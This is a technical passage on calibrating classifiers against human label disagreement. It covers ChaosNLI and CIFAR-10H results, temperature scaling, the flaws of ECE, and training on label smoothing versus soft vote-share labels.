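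This pattern depends on how confident the models are. When Zhang and colleagues smoothed RoBERTa's predictions further, it came closer to the votes on the disputed SNLI items than on the clear ones. *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?* (Lee, An and Thorne, 2023) reports an extreme case from a test of nine language models on the 100 ChaosNLI items with the most disagreement. Stable Vicuna, which has 13 billion parameters, had the lowest accuracy, at 42.7%, and the best Jensen–Shannon distance, at 0.189. The most accurate model, Flan-T5-XXL, had an accuracy of 52.0% and a distance of 0.300. GPT-3 (text-davinci-003, 175 billion parameters) had an accuracy of 50.0% and a distance of 0.435. Lee and colleagues call Stable Vicuna's result a coincidence, noting that it was the least accurate model on the full dataset. It was also uncertain about most items, and any model that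 spreads its probability widely will come close to the votes when they are nearly even.

### Whether larger models come closer

Nie and colleagues concluded that larger models are not always better at matching the votes. The evidence for this is strong on KL but weak on Jensen–Shannon distance. The large versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa were more accurate than the base versions on all three parts of ChaosNLI. On KL, the large version was worse in seven of nine comparisons. On Jensen–Shannon distance, it was worse only on the MNLI part, by 0.004 to 0.010, and better on the other two.

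Lee and colleagues also found that larger models were not consistently closer to the human label distribution. GPT-3 had a distance of 0.348 on the SNLI part and 0.373 on the MNLI part, much worse than RoBERTa-large, which has only 355 million parameters. The entropy of GPT-3's predictions was below 0.1 on most items. Stable Vicuna had a smaller distance on the MNLI part, 0.303, but this is almost exactly the distance of a uniform guess, and its accuracy was only 45.4% against GPT-3's 63.3%. Size mostly helped within the Flan-T5 family, which Google trained on many language tasks including NLI. The distance on the MNLI part fell from 0.299 at 780 million parameters to 0.272 at 3 billion and 0.271 at 11 billion. On the SNLI part it fell from 0.341 to 0.255 and then rose to 0.270.

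Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, reached the opposite conclusion from Nie and colleagues. They tested Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and three Mistral models. All were base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained further to follow instructions. The larger models came closer to the votes than the smaller ones, and all six beat a uniform guess on the MNLI part. The researchers also trained an 8-billion and a 70-billion model from scratch, and the gap to the votes shrank steadily during training. All the models remained much farther from the votes than the second human group. The paper calls its measure a divergence but compares it with the distances from 2020, so comparisons among its own models are more reliable than those with the older classifiers.

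The study of written and photographic premises by Riedler and colleagues, from November 2026, reports accuracy and distance side by side for several sizes of each model. The results for the written pairs are:

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Accuracy (%) | TVD | Jensen–Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4, 12, 27 | 71.5, 79.6, 82.8 | 0.325, 0.268, 0.245 | 0.367, 0.309, 0.289 |
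| InternVL3.5 | 2, 4, 8 | 81.0, 91.4, 89.6 | 0.253, 0.185, 0.196 | 0.322, 0.244, 0.249 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | 4, 8 | 85.1, 87.3 | 0.224, 0.204 | 0.301, 0.278 |
| Molmo2 | 4, 8 | 90.0, 88.7 | 0.191, 0.203 | 0.253, 0.261 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2, 8 | 70.1, 91.4 | 0.337, 0.197 | 0.377, 0.248 |

Within every family, the models rank in the same order by accuracy and by both distances. Model size matches that order less consistently. The largest model is best in three families, but in InternVL3.5 and Molmo2 the 4-billion-parameter version is more accurate and closer to the votes than the 8-billion one.

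The measures can still conflict across model families. The 4-billion-parameter LLaVA model is more accurate than the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and has a smaller TVD but a larger Jensen–Shannon distance. Gemma puts almost all its probability on one label, so its misses are few but large. LLaVA spreads its probability widely and misses most items by a moderate amount, and Jensen–Shannon distance counts moderate misses more heavily than TVD does. For example, if everyone chooses one label and a model gives it 0.8 and the other two labels 0.1 each, TVD is 0.20 but Jensen–Shannon distance is 0.33.

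With photographs as premises, accuracy was much lower, and the rankings by accuracy and by distance no longer matched in three families. The 2-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 model was the most accurate of its family, but the 8-billion one was closest to the votes. Among the Gemma models, the 27-billion version was slightly more accurate than the 12-billion one but slightly farther from the votes. In Molmo2, the 8-billion version was more accurate and had a smaller TVD than the 4-billion one, but its Jensen–Shannon distance was larger by 0.002.

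### What may explain the reversal

The 2020 classifiers and the Llama models differ greatly in size, and they also differ in training. The classifiers were trained on hundreds of thousands of examples with one label each, while the Llama base models were given only a few worked examples in the prompt.

The changed majority labels in ChaosNLI suggest that training on the original labels matters. All nine classifiers matched the original MNLI labels better than the new ones, probably because they had learned the original dataset's labelling habits. RoBERTa-large scored 67.4% against the old labels and 63.5% against the new. Models that had not learned mainly from the original labels usually did better on the new ones, which come from a larger crowd. This was true of five of the six models that Madaan and colleagues tested, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 57.7% to 67.5%. In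 tests by Lee and colleagues, GPT-3 and the largest Flan-T5 model also gained 8 to 9 points on the MNLI part.

Instruction training may also sharpen predictions, as GPT-3's very low entropy suggests. Madaan and colleagues left instruction-trained versions to future work, so their result does not show whether size still helps after that training. The Flan-T5 results suggest that it sometimes does.

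Part of the benefit may simply come from learning which label is most plausible, which brings a weak model closer to the votes. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model matched the majority label on 51.0% of the MNLI items, where always answering "entailment" would score 46.3%. The 405-billion model reached 69.7%. Riedler and colleagues saw a similar jump in Qwen3, a text-only model. Between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, its accuracy rose from 42.1% to 81.4% and its TVD fell from 0.556 to 0.259. The 2020 classifiers had already learned this on the SNLI part, so further gains in accuracy had less effect on distance.

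*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) shows that comparing models by size can mislead when the models are weak. After a temperature correction fitted to single labels, the Brier score against the votes got worse from DistilBERT to BERT-large on the SNLI part and better on the MNLI part. But BERT-large was the least accurate of the three models on the SNLI part, at 53.4%, and all three scored only 50% to 53% on the MNLI part, so the differences are weak evidence about the effect of size itself.

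The distance also depends on how the probabilities are obtained. Nie and colleagues used the classifier's own softmax, while Madaan and colleagues and Riedler and colleagues used the model's scores for the answer letters. On 300 random items, Lee and colleagues compared using the probabilities of the numbered answer options with sampling many answers and counting them. For a 30-billion-parameter version of OPT-IML, switching from option probabilities to sampled answers, given by name instead of by number, reduced the distance from 0.273 to 0.233 and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 72.7% against 72.0%. For Stable Vicuna, sampling raised the distance from 0.328 to about 0.50. These changes are larger than most of the differences between base and large classifiers in 2020.

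The choice of items could explain why accuracy and distance agree so well in the study by Riedler and colleagues. At least four of the five annotators agreed on 173 of the study's 225 written pairs, and the average entropy of the votes was 0.47 bits. In ChaosNLI, the average was 0.80 bits for the SNLI part and about 1.07 for the MNLI part. When nearly everyone agrees, a confident correct answer is also close to the votes, so the two scores are less likely to conflict.

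## Temperature scaling: calibration error falls while accuracy stays the same

Softening RoBERTa's predictions with a single temperature brought them closer to the ChaosNLI votes without changing any of its answers. This correction, called temperature scaling, is a very common way to reduce a classifier's calibration error after training. It can change any score that depends on the probabilities, but not the error rate.

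*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces temperature scaling to a 1958 test by the statistician D. R. Cox for forecasts with two outcomes. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) applied it to image and document classifiers, most of which had an ECE between 4% and 10% before scaling. A network that already labels nearly all its training items correctly can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. During part of its training, one network's error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its cross-entropy on the same images rose.

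### How it works

Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same positive number T before the softmax:

qₖ(T) = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Setting T = 1 leaves the predictions unchanged. A T above 1 moves them toward an even split, and a T below 1 moves them toward certainty. Mattei and Loureiro show that the entropy of the prediction rises with T unless all the scores are equal. Temperature scaling can be done without the raw scores, by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

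Developers choose the T that minimises average cross-entropy on labelled items the model did not train on. Mattei and Loureiro prove that exactly one value is best if the model gets at least one of these items wrong. If it gets them all right, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the fitted model becomes completely certain.

The confident Model A from the 62/25/13 item shows the effect:

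| Temperature | Entailment, neutral, contradiction | TVD | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.83, 0.08, 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.61, 0.19, 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.44, 0.28, 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

Model A's answer is entailment in every row. No temperature can bring the TVD below 0.06, because the model gives neutral and contradiction equal probabilities at every temperature, while 25 people chose one and 13 chose the other.

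### Why the labels keep their order

Take any two labels j and k with zⱼ > zₖ. The softmax denominator is the same for both, so it cancels in their ratio:

qⱼ(T) / qₖ(T) = exp((zⱼ − zₖ) / T)

Because zⱼ − zₖ and T are both positive, the exponent is positive and the ratio is greater than 1. Label j therefore stays more probable than label k at every temperature, and labels with equal scores stay tied. This holds for every pair, so changing T cannot change the ranking or the top label on any item, and the error rate and the per-annotator error rate stay the same. Raising T only moves the ratio closer to 1.

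Softening also cannot correct a wrong ranking. Model C ranks neutral above entailment on the 62/25/13 item at every temperature. Any prediction with the wrong top label on that item has a TVD of at least 0.185, so no temperature can bring Model C's TVD below that.

Corrections more flexible than temperature scaling can change a model's top label, and therefore its accuracy. Matrix scaling, for example, multiplies the raw scores by a fitted matrix and adds an offset, which can reorder the labels. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only correction of this linear kind that never changes a top label. Extra flexibility can also hurt calibration. On a 110-layer network with 100 image classes, Guo and colleagues cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% with temperature scaling, while matrix scaling raised it to 25.5%.

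The proof assumes that the model scores a fixed list of labels together. Language models usually apply the temperature separately to each token they generate, which can change the most probable complete answer. For example, a model might begin its answer with word A (probability 0.6) or word B (probability 0.4). A has two possible endings, with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, and B has only one. At T = 1, the answer beginning with B is the most probable, at 0.40 against 0.33 and 0.27 for the two beginning with A. With T = 0.5 at each step, the probability of B's answer falls to 0.31, and that of A's likelier answer rises to 0.41.

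### RoBERTa on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI

Baan and colleagues trained RoBERTa on SNLI and tested it on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, averaging results over three random seeds. Scaling with a temperature of 2.0 left accuracy at 0.74. It reduced ECE by almost 80%, from 0.14 to 0.03, but reduced the average TVD between the model's predictions and the human votes by only about 15%, from 0.26 to 0.22.

They chose the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on the test items themselves, and regard the result as an unrealistic upper limit on what the method can do. That limit applies only to ECE, so a temperature chosen to minimise TVD might have brought the predictions somewhat closer to the votes.

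The average TVD also doesn't show how the errors on individual items changed. After scaling, fewer items had a very large TVD, but fewer also had a TVD near zero. For example, suppose a model predicts (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) for two items, and the votes are 100/0/0 on one and 62/25/13 on the other. With T = 2, both predictions become (0.80, 0.12, 0.08). The TVD on the disputed item falls from 0.35 to 0.18, but on the unanimous item it rises from 0.03 to 0.20. The average is 0.19 before and after scaling. Scaling uses the same temperature for every item, so it cannot separate two items to which the model gives the same scores.

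Scaling also turned RoBERTa from too certain to too uncertain. The entropy of its predictions was on average 0.26 below that of the votes before scaling and 0.12 above it afterwards. The scaled model also gave noticeable probability to its third choice, which people rarely do. *Distributed NLI* (2021) likewise found that a recalibrated model predicted too much disagreement, while the original model and versions based on Bayesian inference predicted too little.

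### A perfect forecast with a poor calibration score

Baan and colleagues start from a simple requirement: a classifier that predicts the human label distribution exactly should count as perfectly calibrated. ECE does not meet it. Consider a predictor that returns the vote shares of each item. Its top label is always the majority label, so its accuracy is 1.00 in every confidence group. Its confidence is the share of people who chose that label, which is below 1 wherever anyone disagreed. The gap in each group is then one minus the average confidence, and over the whole dataset:

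ECE = 1 − (average share of the majority label)

On the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, a perfect forecast of the votes has an ECE of 0.25, so the unscaled RoBERTa, with an ECE of 0.14, looks better calibrated. A variant of ECE that uses every label's probability instead of only the top one has the same problem. Its error is 16% for the perfect forecast, 10% for the unscaled RoBERTa and 5% for the scaled RoBERTa.

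The perfect forecast gets every majority label right, so fitting temperature scaling to those labels pushes the temperature toward zero, and the model ends up giving each majority label a probability of 1. Its ECE falls from 0.25 to 0, while its average TVD rises from 0 to 0.25. Its accuracy stays at 1.00.

The same effect occurs in ordinary models. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* explains that when a model already picks the majority label on a disputed item, its loss against that label always falls as its confidence rises toward 1, but its loss against the votes is lowest when its confidence is near the majority's actual share. A temperature fitted to majority labels is therefore too low. For one image classifier, the best temperature was 2.03 for majority labels and 3.18 for the votes.

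The paper demonstrates this on an artificial dataset with three clusters of points. Annotators agree on two of the clusters and split 70/30 on the middle one. Temperature scaling fitted to majority labels gave T = 0.62, which made the model more confident. ECE against majority labels fell from 3.25% to 1.11%. When the correct answer was instead drawn at random from the annotators' votes, ECE averaged over 100 draws rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. Two other standard corrections gave almost the same result, so the increase comes from fitting to majority labels rather than from temperature scaling itself.

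Drawing the correct answer at random from the human votes fixes the flaw that Baan and colleagues identified. If 70% of people choose the top label on a group of items and the model's confidence there is 0.70, the drawn vote will match that label 70% of the time, so a perfect forecast has an ECE of about zero.

Dogah compared temperatures fitted to single labels with temperatures fitted to votes for three image classifiers and three language classifiers, testing the language classifiers on both parts of ChaosNLI. The vote-based temperature was higher in all nine cases, by a factor of 1.26 to 3.48. For DistilBERT on the SNLI part, it improved the Brier score against the votes from 0.184 to 0.140 but worsened ECE against the majority labels from 0.091 to 0.130. The higher temperature improved both scores in the other five language cases, probably because those models were too confident even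 when measured against the majority labels.

### Three measures to replace ECE

Baan and colleagues propose three measures that compare the model's predictions with the votes on each item, so the items don't need to be grouped by confidence. The perfect forecast gets a perfect score on all three.

The entropy error is the entropy of the prediction minus the entropy of the votes, H(q) − H(p). It is positive when the model is less certain than people. Positive and negative errors cancel in a plain average, so papers usually average the absolute values. Temperature scaling reduced RoBERTa's average absolute error from 0.30 to 0.21. Like entropy correlation, entropy error does not depend on which labels receive the probability. A prediction of (0.13, 0.62, 0.25) for the 62/25/13 item has zero entropy error but the wrong top label.

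The ranking score, RankCS, is the share of items on which the model puts all the labels in the same order as the votes:

RankCS = (number of items where q and p rank the labels identically) / N

RankCS is stricter than accuracy, which depends only on the top-ranked label. RoBERTa's RankCS was 0.62 and its accuracy 0.74, so on 12% of the items it predicted the majority label but reversed the order of the other two. Temperature scaling keeps the order of the labels, so RankCS was still 0.62 after scaling.

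RankCS ignores the size of the probabilities, as *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) points out. A prediction of (0.35, 0.33, 0.32) gets a perfect score on the 62/25/13 item despite a TVD of 0.27. A single vote can also change the human ranking. On an item with votes of 97/2/1, one person switching from the second label to the third would reverse the order of those two labels. Baan and colleagues don't specify how to treat ties, which occur on every unanimous item with three labels because two of them have no votes.

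The distribution error is the TVD between the votes and the prediction on each item. Baan and colleagues consider it the strictest and most informative of the three measures. They recommend looking at its whole distribution across items as well as its average, since the average alone would not have shown that scaling made good predictions worse. By this measure, even the scaled RoBERTa was far worse than predictions made from a sample of 20 people's votes.

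Later studies of language models have adopted these measures. Lee and colleagues found that distribution error and Jensen–Shannon distance followed similar patterns across their models and suggested that one might be enough. *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024) reports the entropy and distribution errors alongside cross-entropy and Jensen–Shannon divergence because the field has no agreed standard.

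### Whether calibration recovers the votes

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Capture Human Disagreement Distributions by Calibrated Networks for Natural Language Inference*, argue that a well-calibrated model already captures human disagreement, so there is no need to pay for extra votes. They trained BERT-base on the single labels of SNLI and MNLI and then scaled its predictions. They tested it on ChaosNLI and on about 36,000 other items with five votes each:

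| Test items | Temperature | Accuracy | ECE | Jensen–Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI, SNLI part | 1.0, 1.2, 2.0 | 0.748 | 0.134, 0.109, 0.024 | 0.244, 0.227, 0.200 |
| ChaosNLI, MNLI part | 1.0, 1.5, 4.0 | 0.559 | 0.297, 0.226, 0.030 | 0.343, 0.290, 0.233 |
| SNLI, five votes | 1.0, 1.2 | 0.926 | 0.019, 0.004 | 0.165, 0.174 |
| MNLI, five votes | 1.0, 1.5 | 0.868 | 0.055, 0.014 | 0.190, 0.220 |

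On ChaosNLI, both ECE and the distance to the votes fell. Wang and colleagues see this as support for their claim, although the figures for the SNLI part closely resemble those of Baan and colleagues. ECE fell by 82% and the distance by 18%, which left the scaled model's distance at 0.200, still more than three times the 0.061 between two groups of people.

The claim that no extra votes are needed is also weaker than it seems, because Wang and colleagues chose the temperatures of 2.0 and 4.0 on the test items, whose majority labels come from 100 votes each. They acknowledge that this is not a valid way to choose them and present it only as a case study. The temperatures of 1.2 and 1.5, which they chose on the five-vote items, removed much less of the error.

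On the five-vote items, ECE fell but the distance to the votes rose. Wang and colleagues suspect that five votes estimate the human label distribution poorly. That may be part of the reason, since five people often agree where 100 would not. But people also largely agree on most of these items, and softening a confident correct prediction on such an item moves it away from the votes, as happened to RoBERTa's best predictions.

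The agreement on the SNLI part may also be partly a coincidence. A model is calibrated against majority labels when its confidence equals its accuracy, and BERT's accuracy there was 0.75. The majority label's average share of the votes was also 0.75, as the perfect forecast's ECE of 0.25 implies. Matching BERT's confidence to its accuracy therefore also gave it the right average confidence for the votes. A model that was 90% accurate on these items would need an average confidence of 0.90 to be calibrated against majority labels, well above the 0.75 share.

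Wang and colleagues also tested label smoothing by training BERT further on the five-vote items. Compared with training on the vote shares, smoothing gave a lower ECE on the SNLI part (0.029 against 0.051) but a larger distance (0.233 against 0.192). On the MNLI part, smoothing did better on both measures. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of cyberbullying severity, points out that smoothing moves the same share of probability on every item, so it carries no information about how people split on a particular one.

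### Tasks with one correct answer

The argument against ECE applies only when there is no single right answer. Guo and colleagues were considering tasks that do have one, such as a car detecting pedestrians or a diagnostic system deciding when to hand a case to a doctor. In these tasks, the model's probability should be its chance of being right, and the share of people who would give the same answer matters only as evidence of what the right answer is.

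In such tasks, vote shares can be miscalibrated. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) gives an example with 40 questions, four options each and 100 annotators. The leading option has 60% of the votes on some questions and 80% on the others. For these shares to be probabilities of being correct, the majority answer must be right on 60% of the first group and 80% of the second, but its accuracy on the second group is not 80%. Annotators can share a mistake, as happened when 97 of them accepted the hypothesis ending in "said the report". A model that copied their votes would be confidently wrong if the task had a strict answer.

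Majority-based calibration therefore needs reliable labels. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows how annotators' mistakes distort ECE when there are two labels. Suppose an annotator marks 90% of truly toxic comments as toxic, but also 10% of harmless ones. If a perfectly calibrated model gives a group of comments a 0.9 probability of being toxic, 90% of them are toxic. The annotator will mark 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them as toxic, so the model looks overconfident by 0.08. Collecting more items does not reduce this bias, and averaging several annotators' labels or taking their majority does not remove it in general.

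### Calibrated on average and wrong on every item

Even when calibration error is measured against the human votes instead of the majority label, it can be zero for a model whose predictions are far from those votes. Suppose 90 of 100 people choose the first of two labels on one item, and 10 of 100 choose it on another. A model predicts 50/50 for both. Kohli's calibration error against the votes groups items by the probability the model gives to a label, then compares that probability with the average share of people who chose it. Both items fall into the group at 0.5, where the average human share is (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5. The calibration error is therefore zero, although the TVD is 0.4 on each item.

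A model that predicts 80/20 for the first item and 20/80 for the second is much closer to the votes, with a TVD of 0.1 on each. Its calibration error is also 0.1, because 90% of people chose the label it gives a probability of 0.8 and 10% chose the one it gives 0.2. The uninformative model therefore ranks first on calibration error and last on TVD.

The two measures differ because calibration error averages over the group before taking the absolute difference, so a prediction that is too low on one item can cancel one that is too high on another. TVD takes the absolute difference on each item, so these errors cannot cancel. With two labels, the calibration error against the votes therefore never exceeds the average TVD. A model with a small average TVD must be well calibrated, but a well-calibrated model can still have a large TVD. Temperature scaling cannot help the uninformative model either,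 because its two raw scores are equal on both items and it predicts 50/50 at every temperature.

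## Training on the spread of votes: CIFAR-10H images and ChaosNLI sentences

Temperature scaling can only rescale what a model has already learned. Developers can teach a model which items divide people by training it on the vote shares (a soft label) instead of the majority label (a hard label). In the experiments below, this consistently brought predictions closer to the votes on disputed items. Accuracy rose in some experiments and barely changed in others.

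### Fifty-one votes on each photograph

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, built CIFAR-10H by collecting 511,400 judgements on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of photographs 32 pixels wide. Each photograph shows one of ten things, such as a cat, a ship or a truck. Each of 2,571 people sorted 200 images, which gave an average of 51 votes per image. The researchers chose CIFAR-10 partly because its images are so small that people sometimes confuse them, but most of the disagreement falls on about 30% of the images.

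They took eight image networks, trained them on the 50,000 other CIFAR-10 images with one official label each, and then continued the training (fine-tuning) on 9,000 CIFAR-10H images. They tested on the remaining 1,000 and repeated this ten times with different test images. The results for VGG, one of the older networks, were:

| Fine-tuning target for VGG | Cross-entropy against the votes | Cross-entropy against the official labels |
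|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| Official labels | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Official labels with mixup | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Average vote shares of the image's category | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Vote shares of the image | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| One vote drawn at random in each pass | 0.35 | 0.21 |

Fine-tuning on the votes instead of the official labels cut cross-entropy against held-out votes from 0.54 to 0.34. Since the entropy of the votes is fixed, KL divergence fell by the same amount. Cross-entropy against the official labels hardly changed, rising from 0.20 to 0.21, so an evaluation against those labels alone would have missed nearly all of the improvement. That measure depends only on the probability of the official label, whose geometric mean fell from 0.82 to 0.81. Peterson and colleagues report no loss of accuracy in any network fine-tuned on human votes.

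Category averages give every cat photograph the same target, which records how often people confuse cats with dogs in general. Training on these averages produced 0.12 of the 0.20 improvement, and training on the votes for each image added the other 0.08. Mixup, which blends two images and their labels in the same proportion, helped less. Its soft labels reflect the blending and not how much one thing looks like another.

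Averaged over the eight networks trained from scratch on the 9,000 images, accuracy on the 50,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 images also rose, from 83.5% with official labels to 84.5% with votes, and cross-entropy fell from 0.7 to 0.5. Training on votes also made the networks about 5% better at naming people's second choice for an image. On a harder test with unfamiliar animals and objects, such as gazelles that counted as deer, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4% and cross-entropy fell from 2.9 to 1.8. The networks trained on votes were much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right, which lowers cross-entropy without correcting any answers.

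Lower cross-entropy also did not always come with higher accuracy on adversarial images. Peterson and colleagues altered each test image slightly, in the direction that most increased the network's loss. Cross-entropy was lower for all eight networks fine-tuned on votes, but accuracy was higher for only five. For PyramidNet, cross-entropy fell from 5.7 to 2.8, but accuracy also fell, from 22% to 19%.

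### DeBERTa with hard, smoothed and soft labels

Votes are expensive, and label smoothing also produces soft targets at no extra cost. Kohli therefore used it as a control in an experiment on ChaosNLI. With K labels, a majority label y and a smoothing strength α, the smoothed target for label k is:

tₖ = (1 − α) · [k = y] + α / K

The bracket equals 1 for the majority label and 0 for the others. With three labels and α = 0.3, every item gets 0.8 on its majority label and 0.1 on each of the other two.

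Kohli started with DeBERTa-v3-base, an 86-million-parameter classifier already trained for NLI on three single-label datasets. He trained it further on 2,179 SNLI and MNLI items from ChaosNLI, used 467 for tuning and tested on another 467. The hard label for each item was the majority label among its 100 votes, and the soft label was the full set of vote shares. The figures are averages over five training runs. The calibration error against the votes compares predicted probabilities with average vote shares in groups of items.

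| Training | Accuracy | ECE | KL | Brier score | Calibration error against the votes | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.769 | 0.036 | 0.226 | 0.118 | 0.090 | 0.487 |
| Hard labels, then temperature scaling | 0.769 | 0.038 | 0.212 | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.491 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.05 | 0.765 | 0.047 | 0.199 | 0.109 | 0.077 | 0.489 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.1 | 0.762 | 0.049 | 0.182 | 0.103 | 0.064 | 0.487 |
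| Smoothing, α = 0.2 | 0.764 | 0.077 | 0.175 | 0.098 | 0.052 | 0.483 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.3 | 0.774 | 0.099 | 0.177 | 0.095 | 0.050 | 0.460 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.5 | 0.775 | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.103 | 0.068 | 0.446 |
| Soft labels | 0.778 | 0.098 | 0.136 | 0.079 | 0.031 | 0.643 |

Soft labels cut KL divergence by 40% and raised entropy correlation from 0.487 to 0.643. Accuracy rose by 0.009, or about four of the 467 test items, and the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Calibration got worse, with ECE rising from 0.036 to 0.098.

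Some of soft-label training's advantage on KL arises because it minimises KL divergence to the vote shares and the other methods do not. Kohli partly addresses this with the Brier score and entropy correlation, which none of the models were trained to optimise. He also repeated the experiment, training on the votes of 80 annotators and testing on those of the other 20. KL was 0.171 for soft labels against 0.212 for the best smoothed model, and entropy correlation was 0.577 against 0.417. The advantage therefore does not come from memorising one set of annotators' votes, although all 100 annotators came from the same pool.

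### Why smoothing comes closer without finding the disputed items

Suppose all 100 people choose entailment on one item and split 62/25/13 on another. A model trained on hard labels might predict (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) for both. Its KL divergence is 0.02 on the unanimous item and 0.85 on the disputed one, an average of 0.44. A model that has learned the smoothed target with α = 0.3 predicts (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for both. Its KL divergence is 0.22 on the unanimous item and 0.11 on the disputed one, an average of 0.16.

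The average distance falls by almost two thirds because the smoothed model avoids near-zero probabilities, but the model still treats the two items identically. Smoothing softens every target by the same amount, so it cannot teach a model which items people disagree on.

Kohli's results show the same trade when the test items are sorted into thirds by the entropy of their votes. The table gives the average KL divergence:

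| Training | Most agreement | Middle third | Most disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.3 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.5 | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| Soft labels | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

Smoothing with α = 0.3 gave the same distance in every third of the items. It helped where people disagreed and did slight harm where they agreed. With α = 0.5, the target is 0.67 on the majority label and 0.17 on each of the others. This target is close enough to the votes on the most disputed items that the smoothed model beat the soft-label model there, but its distance on the clearest items was more than twice that of the soft-label model. Heavy smoothing would therefore rank above training on real votes if the dataset contained only disputed items.

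Strong smoothing also lowered entropy correlation slightly, from 0.487 to 0.446. Kohli cites an earlier analysis of the training gradients, which found that smoothing holds back the top raw score more on correct predictions than on wrong ones. As a result, the model's confidence separates correct from wrong predictions less clearly.

Temperature scaling after training did not close the gap either. After scaling, the best smoothed model reached a KL of 0.161 and an entropy correlation of 0.494. Scaling improved the soft-label model only slightly, lowering its KL from 0.135 to 0.127 in a repeat run. *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (Sevetlidis, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why later corrections can fail. Suppose two equally common kinds of yes-or-no item have true probabilities of yes of 0.51 and 0.99. The best answer is yes for both, so a network that keeps only the information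 needed for accuracy can merge them. Any later layer that receives the merged signal must give both the same forecast, and the best one is 0.75. The error rate is unchanged, but the average log loss rises by 0.19 nats per item.

In general, the loss equals the average KL divergence from the true probabilities to the best forecast that the retained information allows. The theorem covers networks that keep only the information accuracy requires. Real networks keep more than that, as the hard-label DeBERTa's entropy correlation of 0.487 shows, but they evidently don't keep everything.

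### Splitting the Brier score

Earlier work on weather forecasts split the Brier score into parts, and Kohli adapts the split to vote shares. For each label k, the procedure sorts the items into groups by the probability the model gives to k. Write q̄ⱼₖ for the average predicted probability in group j, p̄ⱼₖ for the average vote share in that group, p̄ₖ for the average vote share over all N items, and nⱼ for the number of items in the group. Then:

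Brier ≈ reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = (1/N) Σₖ Σⱼ nⱼ (q̄ⱼₖ − p̄ⱼₖ)²

resolution = (1/N) Σₖ Σⱼ nⱼ (p̄ⱼₖ − p̄ₖ)²

uncertainty = (1/N) Σₖ Σᵢ (pᵢₖ − p̄ₖ)²

Reliability is a calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much the votes differ between groups, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the votes and equals the score of a model that always predicts the average vote shares. The model that predicted 50/50 for both a 90/10 item and a 10/90 item has perfect reliability and no resolution, because it puts both items in one group, where the average vote is 50/50.

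| Training | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Sum | Brier score computed directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.033 | 0.160 | 0.247 | 0.120 | 0.118 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.3 | 0.012 | 0.161 | 0.247 | 0.098 | 0.095 |
| Soft labels | 0.005 | 0.171 | 0.247 | 0.081 | 0.079 |

The sums differ slightly from the direct scores because grouping ignores variation inside each group. Smoothing improved the total by 0.022, 0.021 of it from better reliability. Soft labels improved it by a further 0.017, 0.010 of it from better resolution. Smoothing thus corrected the general level of the probabilities, and only soft labels improved the sorting of items.

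A model that is equally uncertain about every item can still have a resolution well above zero. Kohli's smoothed model scores 0.161 out of a possible 0.247 because it separates items that people mostly call entailment from items they mostly call contradiction. Kohli describes resolution as a measure of how well a model sorts items by ambiguity and expects it to be near zero for such a model, which is too strong given these figures. Knowing the majority label already provides most of the resolution, so the gain from 0.161 to 0.171 looks small, while entropy correlation, which ignores the identity of the labels, rises from 0.460 to 0.643.

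### Opposite results on calibration error

The hard-label DeBERTa had the lowest ECE, although its predictions were farthest from the votes. The soft-label model and the model smoothed with α = 0.3 had almost the same ECE (0.098 and 0.099), although one tracked human disagreement far better than the other. The soft-label model probably has a high ECE for the same reason that a perfect forecast of the votes does. The model's confidence follows the majority label's share, which averages 0.75 on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI and probably less on the MNLI part, while the model's accuracy is 0.778.

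The result was the reverse on photographs. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, trained an 18-layer network from scratch on 8,000 CIFAR-10H images and tested it on the other 2,000, with ten repetitions. Entropy correlation here is rank-based.

| Training target | Accuracy | KL | Brier score | ECE | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.857 | 0.575 | 0.194 | 0.070 | 0.290 |
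| Label smoothing | 0.859 | 0.473 | 0.179 | 0.060 | 0.212 |
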